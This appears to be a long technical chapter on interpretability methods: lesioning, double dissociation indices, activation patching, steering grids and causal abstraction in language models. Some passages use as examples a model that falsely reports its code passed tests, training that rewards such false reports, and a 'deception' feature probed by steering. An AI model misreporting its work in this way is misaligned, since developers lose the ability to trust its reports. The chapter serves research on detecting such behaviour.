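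Two other studies, by Wang and colleagues in 2025 and 2026, had reported that lesions in language models reproduce recognised types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues tested this by scoring 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia, in the same way. They found that some lesions resembled certain types more than others, but that the differences were much larger than the resemblances:

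| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set that speech specialists had scored, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model outputs did. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition, and the human samples were not all responses to the same prompts. Still, the comparison is a reason not to name a damaged model's condition after the human syndrome it most resembles, since some syndrome will always be the closest match, even if the match is poor.

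The results for other models also show limits to universality. Across the three families, the average symptom profiles were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.97. But models trained to follow instructions had 81 per cent fewer symptoms than their base versions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing one component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and only damage to several layers together produced selective effects.

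### Double dissociations between subspaces

A network could keep two computations separate even though every neuron takes part in both. For example, task A might use the sum of two neurons' activations, while task B uses their difference. If the activations are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, which ruins both tasks. Subtracting the average, 2, from each original activation instead gives 1 and −1. This reduces the sum to 0 but leaves the difference at 2, so task A fails while task B still works.

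In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (October 2026) search systematically for such directions. They try to divide a network's internal state into three subspaces (groups of directions), with one for task A, one for task B and one for the remainder. They begin with groups of whole neurons, then allow rotations, as in the example, and finally allow directions that are not at right angles.

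They test each division by removing one part at a time and measure the result with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(S_A, S_B) - \max(C_A, C_B),\ 0\big)$$

For each task, *S* is the drop in accuracy when the researchers remove that task's own part, and *C* is the drop when they remove the other task's part. The index is the smaller *S* minus the larger *C*, so a strong effect in one direction can't make up for a weak effect in the other. If the *S* values are 0.40 and 0.35 and the *C* values are 0.05 and 0.03, the index is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

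The researchers trained networks of 256 units on 11 simple tasks, which included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They trained two versions, which used different functions (softplus and tanh) to turn a unit's input into its activation. Earlier research had found groups of specialised units in the softplus version but not in the tanh version.

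| How the network was divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons, ranked by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing only whole neurons would have revealed no double dissociation, and a researcher might have concluded that the two tasks shared all their components. Coltheart's worry about the brain's layout applies here in another form, because the network did have separate components, but no lesion to whole neurons could damage one and spare the other.

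A search this flexible might find a double dissociation in anything, so it needs controls. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, the index never rose above 0.052, even with the best settings. In another set of networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned divisions scored 0.26 on average. Random divisions with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and divisions learned from shuffled answers scored 0.01. These controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artefact of the search. An index of 0.26 is also larger than it looks, because the intact networks chose correctly between two answers about 87 per cent of the time, and losing the relevant information entirely would lower their accuracy to chance, a drop of only about 0.37.

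The index does not resolve Chater's objection. The parts it finds may be the only places where two otherwise shared computations differ, and the remainder can also contain information that both tasks use. A high index supports the claim that it is possible to disrupt one task and leave the other largely intact, which is useful, but it doesn't show what either part computes.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues did not test how ablation affects the behaviour of these models, although their abstract says that syntax and meaning dissociate "under subspace ablation" in language models. They found that sentences with similar grammar lie close together in one subspace and sentences with similar meanings lie close together in another, which shows that the models encode the two kinds of information separately. Finding out whether the models also use them separately would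 take an experiment like the one on the small networks, which the researchers name as a next step.

The same study also found the single direction that best predicted each variable in the networks that judged motion or colour. The direction for context, meaning which of the two the network had to judge, predicted it almost perfectly. Anyone labelling directions by what they track would have confidently called it the context direction, but removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

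## What patching and steering show

An ablation can show that a model does worse without a component, but not what information the component carried. Activation patching tests that more directly by replacing the component's activation with its value on another input. If the component's label is right, the output should change in a way the researcher can predict.

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a model completes with "Rome", and a component with the label "which landmark the text is about". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the model's activations on such a prompt also carry other information, such as the language of the sentence. Ablating the component could make "Rome" less likely by destroying any of this information. Patching lets the researcher change one thing and hold the rest fixed:

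| Source of the inserted value | What differs | What the label predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in the city of" | The landmark | The answer becomes "Paris" |
| The Colosseum prompt in Italian | The language | The answer stays "Rome" |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" | The fact requested | The answer stays "Rome" |

If the Louvre patch produced "London" or nonsense, the component would clearly matter to the answer, but its label would be wrong or incomplete, which an ablation could not have shown.

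### Measuring a patch in both directions

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure a patch by comparing three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted run uses one with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and the patched run is the corrupted run with one component's clean activation inserted. In each run the researcher measures the logit difference, *LD*, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The effect is the share of the clean run's preference that the patch restores:

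$$\text{effect of restoring} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If *LD* is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the preference for "Paris".

The researcher can also patch the other way, by running the clean prompt and inserting a value from the corrupted run. The effect is then the share of the preference that the patch destroys:

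$$\text{effect of corrupting} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Researchers often call restoring "denoising" and corrupting "noising". The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose component C outputs 1 only if components A and B are both 1 (an AND gate). A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The right-hand column shows an OR gate, where C outputs 1 if either A or B is 1.

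| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, restoring A has an effect of 0 because B is still wrong, but corrupting A has an effect of 1. A researcher who only restored components would dismiss A, and one who only corrupted them would call it essential. Both the effects and the researchers' conclusions are reversed in the OR gate, where A and B back each other up like the two components in the earlier example.

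Restoring a component's clean value in a run on the corrupted prompt tests whether that value is sufficient to bring back the answer. Corrupting the value in a run on the clean prompt tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer, and neither result implies the other.

Sufficiency in this sense is easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, even though the circuit also depends on the head, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. For the same reason, restoring the final layer's whole output at the last token would bring back almost any answer.

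Both verdicts also apply only to the difference between the chosen prompts. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a component that represents "the answer is a country" has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect however much the model relies on it. A badly matched pair causes the opposite error. Suppose a researcher patches a "deception" feature between a transcript with a false report on the model's code and one with a true report. If the tests failed only in the transcript with the false report, the patch may change the model's answer because it transfers the information that the tests failed.

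Patching results can also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key words for similar ones with adding random noise to the numbers that represent those words. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the noise made the most important feed-forward layers look two to five times as important as the swap did. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, the two methods picked out different sets of attention heads, and one head that normally helps looked harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because noise seems to put the model in states that ordinary text does not produce.

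### Patches that open an unused pathway

A component can carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. They measure how far the activations extend along that direction on each input, and replace one amount with the other:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (p' - p)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations on the current input, **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p* and *p*′ are the amounts of **v** on the current input and the other input. One common method, distributed alignment search, trains **v** until patching along it changes the output as the researcher wants.

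Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input *x* to its output *y*:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ is an unused copy of the input. The unit *h*₂ has a strong connection to the output but is 0 on every input. The table shows the results of running the network on *x* = 1 and patching in values from *x* = 5.

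| Patched direction | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *h*₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ in equal parts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The mixed direction passes the test perfectly, although neither half of it affects the output when the model runs normally. The unused copy differs between the two inputs, and the patch carries that difference over to *h*₂, which feeds into the output.

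Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small. The name-completion task requires the model to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained one direction for this in a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant, and another in the model's running internal state just after that layer. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name, as intended.

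| What they patched | Preference lost | After dropping the part that later layers can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | – |
| Direction in the running internal state | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect once the researchers removed the part of it that cannot affect later layers, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The layer has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

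Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test for one also flags good directions. In the three-unit network, *h*₃ plainly carries the signal, but part of the *h*₃ direction counts as unreadable because a change of 2 in *h*₃ and −1 in *h*₂ would cancel out. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch from 5 into 1 along what remains, they get 1.8 instead of 5.

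This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the apparent loss larger, but by the arithmetic it gives an output of 5, so *h*₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction and any patch along it has the full effect. Without rescaling, *h*₃ keeps 20 per cent of its effect and the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent. The test can't distinguish the two in the toy network with or without rescaling, so the argument has to rely on GPT-2.

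Wu and colleagues point out that patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They add that a measure based on lost preference can mislead, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference without changing the behaviour. The warning is fair, but the model in this task initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and losing 47 per cent of that preference cuts the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

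The reply by Wu and colleagues is stronger on another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues propose training the direction on many examples and testing it on new ones.

They also accept that patches of this kind will be common, and they regard them as discoveries about how networks represent information. They are right if the claim is only that changing the direction can change the answer, which the patch does prove. But the patch is poor evidence that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, because swapping the whole layer, including that direction, left the preference for the right name intact. Two parts of the layer could in principle carry the information and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider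 that unlikely.

### States that no input produces

The misleading patch worked by setting *h*₂ to 2, a value that *h*₂ never takes on any input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can create unnatural states even when every inserted value is natural. Suppose that a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough single-coordinate patches will produce an unnatural state for nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

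Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods: patching with an average difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching along trained directions. All three moved the models' internal states away from the natural ones, but this does not make their results wrong. An unnatural state is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore the unnatural part. It does harm if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure. Because the hidden pathway and the normal one can both produce the predicted output, seeing that output doesn't show which one the model used.

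The researchers also tried training the patching method to keep the states it produces close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from natural states without making the patches less accurate. In small synthetic tasks, a version of the method also made patches work better on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers present this work as a first step.

### What a steered direction can do

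Steering is more likely than patching to put a model in a state that no real input produces, because the researcher chooses how much to add. In the three-unit network, adding 2 to *h*₂ raises the output by 4, twice as much as adding 2 to *h*₃. Someone who judged units by steering would rank *h*₂ as the most important, although it contributes nothing on any real input. A strong steering effect shows that the rest of the network would respond to a direction if something activated it that strongly. To learn whether this ever happens, a researcher has to check how active the feature becomes on real inputs and what effect it has at those levels.

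Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure steering systematically. It followed a demonstration that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The researchers steered each of 29 features related to social bias and politics at strengths from −20 to 20 and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The model kept most of its general knowledge at strengths between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

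Within the safe range, many features moved answers in the expected direction, but side effects could be just as large. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers on immigration by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the feature about immigration. The figures are noisy because the researchers drew only ten answers per question, and the model is now old. But their general conclusion that a feature's effects need not match the contexts that activate it has held up.

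### The steering grid

Researchers commonly check a label by steering its feature alone, at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) liken this to reading one cell of a table. They varied the strength, steered several features together, and steered random directions for comparison. Most of their experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with repeats on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

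One Qwen feature was most active where the model said that it had no personal thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

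If the feature simply promoted disclaimers, amplifying it should have kept them frequent. Instead they became rarer, and at a strength of +500 the model wrote like a philosopher, pondering "the nature of thought". A researcher who tested only negative strengths would have confirmed the label.

The numbers alone don't establish that the feature has another coherent effect, because a broken model also stops writing disclaimers. Another tested feature showed a similar rise and fall purely because the model broke down, and 88.9 per cent of the outputs at the highest strength were loops or word salad. With the disclaimer feature at +500, the usual check for loops and very short answers found no problem, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

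The result was cleaner in Gemma. Suppressing a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, and the model referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6 per cent. The text stayed about as varied as before, and 88.9 per cent of the answers passed the stricter check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches and found no other convincing case. However, their screening rule also missed the disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text had usually degraded by the time its style changed, so nobody knows how common such switches are.

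The next experiment combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". With any one of them suppressed at −500, the model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. With all three suppressed at −500, it produced text that was laid out like a recipe but had little content. The heading was "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", and there were meaningless codes where the ingredients and quantities should have been. Testing the features one at a time would have missed this, much as ablating one component at a time misses two components that back each other up.

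Three suppressions also push the model's internal state further than one does, so the damage might come from the size of the push. The researchers therefore steered 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the internal state about as much as the three features did together, and counted the outputs that contained placeholder codes. They also tested the philosophy feature alone at a similar distortion, and five other sets of three features:

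| What they steered | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, twice as strongly | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The 95 per cent intervals are 4.8 to 18.7 per cent for the three features and 0.11 to 0.54 per cent for the random directions, so a push of this size in a random direction seldom causes this failure. Six of the seven cases with the features came from two prompts, the recipe and the tyre, but the failure was also more common with the features within the recipe prompt alone, at 4 of 12 compared with 2 of 400 for the random directions.

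The control counts only codes of the kind that the three features produced, but other directions may do as much harm in other ways. The five other sets of features produced no codes, but up to 54.2 per cent of their outputs had broken down by the ordinary check, compared with 4.2 per cent for the original three. The random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. So the Qwen result shows that these three features cause a particular kind of damage, but it doesn't show that they cause more damage than other directions.

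The repeats on other models used the ordinary check for breakdown, which is fairer. In Gemma, amplifying three features together ruined 58.3 per cent of outputs on unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same size ruined 1.7 per cent. In Llama, suppression ruined 20.8 per cent, while random directions ruined none.

The claim that the features matter *only* jointly is less secure. It holds when each feature gets the same coefficient. But at equal distortion, the intervals for one feature and for three overlap slightly in Qwen, and in Llama, suppressing a single feature strongly enough did about as much damage as suppressing three.

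### The same feature in different contexts

A label such as "Paris" suggests that a feature will affect the output in much the same way wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed. Each context gives one long list of changes, Δ, and the average similarity between pairs of lists measures consistency:

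$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

*C* is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the same words in the same proportions, and about 0 if the changes have nothing in common.

Among features that help the model recall which country a city is in, very few had a single consistent effect: 5 of 7,715 in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. About a third of the features in the last two SAEs, and a seventh in the first, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Most of the rest fitted none of the study's patterns or were too diffuse to summarise. The criteria are strict, and the study covers one layer of one small model.

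A feature with an inconsistent effect can still be important and correctly labelled. Hoang and colleagues also studied features that are active whenever the model copies or looks up something from the prompt. Removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Yet almost none of the features in this group had a consistent effect on the vocabulary. A feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The label "copies a word from earlier" could therefore be accurate even though steering the feature would not reliably produce any particular word.

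Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistent steering effects are across contexts, using 300 features in each of four models. The score is the average similarity, ignoring sign, between a feature's effect in each context and its mean effect. On fresh text, the tested groups of features scored about 0.8 to 0.9 in Pythia-70M and 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models also differ in their SAEs, so size may not explain the difference. The feature was inactive in some of the contexts, so this was a harder test than Hoang and colleagues' removals.

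Duan could partly predict a feature's side effects without steering anything, for example from how closely the feature's direction resembles those of other features. In Llama, the features Duan expected to be clean disturbed fewer other features for the same effect on the output than those expected to be messy (0.209 compared with 0.281), but they were not reliably more consistent. The best predictor differed from model to model. These predictions can help a researcher choose which features to try, but they don't replace measuring the features' effects in the contexts that matter.

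### Controls for patching and steering claims

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026), a study of how a model represents the characters it plays, labels features in Gemma-3-4B more carefully, by the effects of steering them. The researchers amplified and suppressed each feature on 12 prompts in three settings, where the model spoke as itself, played a character or told a story. A judge model then compared the 72 steered texts with 36 unsteered ones. The researchers kept a feature only if at least 10 of 12 texts showed the effect in at least two of the six combinations of setting and amplifying or suppressing. They set aside as "indistinct" the features whose effects differed too much between combinations. However, they steered at twice each feature's highest recorded activation, so even these labels describe what the features can do beyond their usual range.

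For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends combining patches with ablations, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states. With the problems above, a claim that a patched component carries the content in its label needs these checks:

- The two prompts differ in that content and as little else as possible, and the researcher states the expected new answer beforehand.
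- The researcher patches in both directions and reports both effects.
- Anyone who trains or selects a direction tests it on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
- The researcher compares a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component, and repeats it without the part of the direction that later layers can't read.
- Patches of unrelated components, or of the same component from an input with the same content, leave the answer alone.
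- The patched internal state resembles states that real inputs produce.

A steering claim needs a different set, because there the main risks are excessive strength and general damage:

- The researcher tries several strengths of both signs, including strengths that the feature reaches by itself.
- At each strength, a measure of repetition and vocabulary, or a human reader, confirms that the text is still coherent.
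- Random directions and unrelated features that distort the internal state equally do not produce the same effect. The comparison counts every kind of damage, including kinds that the feature under test did not cause.
- The effect appears in several kinds of context, against unsteered text from the same prompts, and the researcher reports what happened on unrelated tasks.

The most informative steering test for the "deception" feature would therefore use the activation strengths it reaches in transcripts where the model misled someone. Suppose steering at those strengths made false reports more common, matched random directions did not, and the model's honest reports on other subjects stayed accurate. That would be much stronger evidence for the label than making the model lie by steering at ten times the feature's usual activation.

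## From a causal effect to a function

A well-controlled steering test could show that the "deception" feature makes false reports more common. Saying that the feature's function is to produce false reports is a stronger claim than saying it has this effect, and how much stronger depends on what "function" means.

### Effects, roles and selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are effects, but most people would call only the pumping its function. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. Pumping helps explain how the body delivers oxygen, and the sound doesn't. Larry Wright had proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan later developed a similar idea in terms of ancestry, in which animals have hearts today because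 their ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

For a feature that tracks grammatical number, the three claims would be:

| Sense | What the claim means | Can the feature malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Changing the feature changes the verb | No |
| Causal role | The feature carries the subject's number to the components that choose the verb | Only by a standard from outside the account |
| Selected effect | The network has the feature because it improved verb predictions in training | Yes, when it fails to do so |

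A causal role describes how the system works now, so it doesn't by itself determine what counts as an error. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that an internal state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. Suppose a network judges whether two shapes match and gets every pair right except one. The algorithm "compare the shapes" describes the network's behavior on all the other pairs, but an algorithm with the exception written in describes its behavior on every pair and implies that it made no mistake. To call the odd answer an error, a researcher has to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference could be justified because simpler descriptions may predict better, or because a larger system may treat the odd answer as a mistake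 and correct it.

Selected effects supply a standard for function, and training is a rough equivalent of selection because it changes weights in directions that reduce the loss. However, gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among competitors that reproduce, and some features may be by-products of others. Ablating a feature in the finished model shows only what it does now, so a claim about its selected effect also needs evidence about training. Such evidence could be that ablating the feature in earlier versions of the model made verb predictions worse while the feature was growing stronger.

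Training may set a different standard from the developers' own. If training rewarded a model for reporting that code had passed its checks, even when it hadn't, a component that produces false reports is doing what training selected it to do. The developers would call this a fault, but the component is working properly in Millikan's sense. From here on, "function" again means a causal role.

### Pearl's ladder

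The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer questions on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this ladder to interpretability in *Position*, using a model's refusals as their example. Grammatical number illustrates the ladder equally well. The component from the earlier example, here called N, has an activation of 9 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones.

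**Association** means that N's activation correlates with plural subjects. Labels are evidence of association, and so are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. A perfect probe shows that N encodes number, but not that the model uses the information in N. It may not even show that N tracks the subject. In "The keys next to the counters", both nouns are plural, so a component that tracked the nearest noun would give the same result. "The key next to the counters" distinguishes the two cases because the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural.

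**Intervention** asks what happens to the verb when a researcher sets N. She could set it to 11 on many sentences with singular subjects and compare

$$P(\text{are} \mid \mathrm{do}(N=11)) \quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{are})$$

If the share of "are" rises from 3 to 80 per cent, N affects the verb in sentences like these. Ablation, patching and steering all provide this kind of causal evidence. The result does not show whether other components could produce the same effect, or whether the effect holds in questions or long sentences.

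**Counterfactual** questions concern one particular run. Suppose the model read "The keys next to the counter", N took the value 9, and the model wrote "is". Would it have written "are" if N had been 11? Pearl's method has three steps. We infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the result under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are claims about interventions.

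This seems too strict for a frozen network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that such a network contains no extra randomness, so the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. A researcher who has saved the prompt, and the random seed if the model samples its words, can rerun that exact case with N at 11 and see what the model writes, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. But claims about function are usually harder to test. For example, the rerun cannot establish whether the model would have written "are" if it had *taken the subject to be plural*, because that depends on which activations amount to doing so, and N may be only one of them.

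Joshi and colleagues also checked how often papers claim more than their methods support. Of 186 claims in 50 papers, about half could be read as belonging to a higher rung than their evidence. A language model made the main annotations, and 84 per cent of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. The estimate of one half depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the scheme can place on the top rung but many researchers use for anything that a probe can read.

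### When several accounts fit

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several answers. A question is identifiable from a body of evidence when every account that fits the evidence gives the same answer. In the earlier network with two identical units, for example, no record of activations could show which unit the output depended on, but ablating each one could.

Interventions can also rule out wrong accounts of what each neuron computes. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 (XOR). It has two neurons, P and Q, and outputs 1 if their sum is greater than 2.

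| Inputs | P | Q | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One possible account is that P is at least 1 when *at least one* input is 1, Q is at least 1 when *not both* are, and the network outputs 1 when P and Q are both at least 1. Another is that P reaches 2 when *only the first* input is 1, Q reaches 2 when *only the second* is, and the network outputs 1 when either P or Q reaches 2. Both accounts fit all four rows, but patching refutes them. Patching P from the inputs (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives a sum of 2 and an output of 0, where the first account predicts 1. Patching P from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) also gives a sum of 2 and an output of 0, where the second account predicts 1.

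Sometimes rival accounts of a network pass every patching test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 parts of the network that solved the task alone, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They then tested two candidate algorithms and found a total of 159 places in the network where patches had exactly the effects that an algorithm predicted, with matches for both algorithms.

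These counts rest on three premises: the behaviour to explain is fixed, an explanation assigns logic gates to neurons, and two explanations are rivals if they differ in the gates or in where the gates are. The last premise can inflate the counts, since a network that computes something twice has two correct locations for it. XOR is also a very simple behaviour that puts few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and then levelled off. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one.

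### Mappings that do the work themselves

Whether a circuit counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between its activations and the algorithm's variables. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the task is to judge whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. A different circuit might compare the first pair but compute the final answer directly from all four shapes, with no component that compares the second pair. A researcher can still calculate the second comparison from the circuit's two internal values, so a suitable translation makes the circuit match the obvious algorithm under every intervention. Under that translation, setting "the first pair matches" to false would mean changing how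 another part of the circuit computes its answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

With no limit on the translation, the test becomes empty. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network, for patches with values from real inputs, under five assumptions:

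- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Every input produces distinct activations in every layer, so a complicated enough mapping can perform the algorithm in place of the network by recovering the input from those activations, calculating the algorithm's answer, and inserting whatever activations produce that answer.

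In the experiments, the fit held without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues got perfect matches on the task of completing a sentence with the right name for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings and test them on new inputs, and results in the same paper support both restrictions. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, and they matched better roughly as the model improved at the task. The complicated mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests it had memorised the names. Still, Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their preference for linear mappings. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* makes the related point that linearity is itself a modelling assumption, which someone has to check against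 examples.

Simple mappings can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control the number of the verb, so that "man" went with "is" and "woman" with "are". English has no such rule, and Pythia-1B does not follow one. A small example shows how the trick works. Let *g* be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let *n* be the direction that sets the verb, with a plural when it is above 0 and a value of −1 here because both subjects are singular. Define a new variable:

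$$z = \frac{g+n}{2}$$

The value of *z* is −1 for "man" and 0 for "woman". A researcher patches *z* from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, raising it from −1 to 0. The mapping can make this change by leaving *g* alone and moving *n* from −1 to 1, which makes the verb plural. This resembles the misleading patch through an unused unit, except that the model does use *n*, though never for gender.

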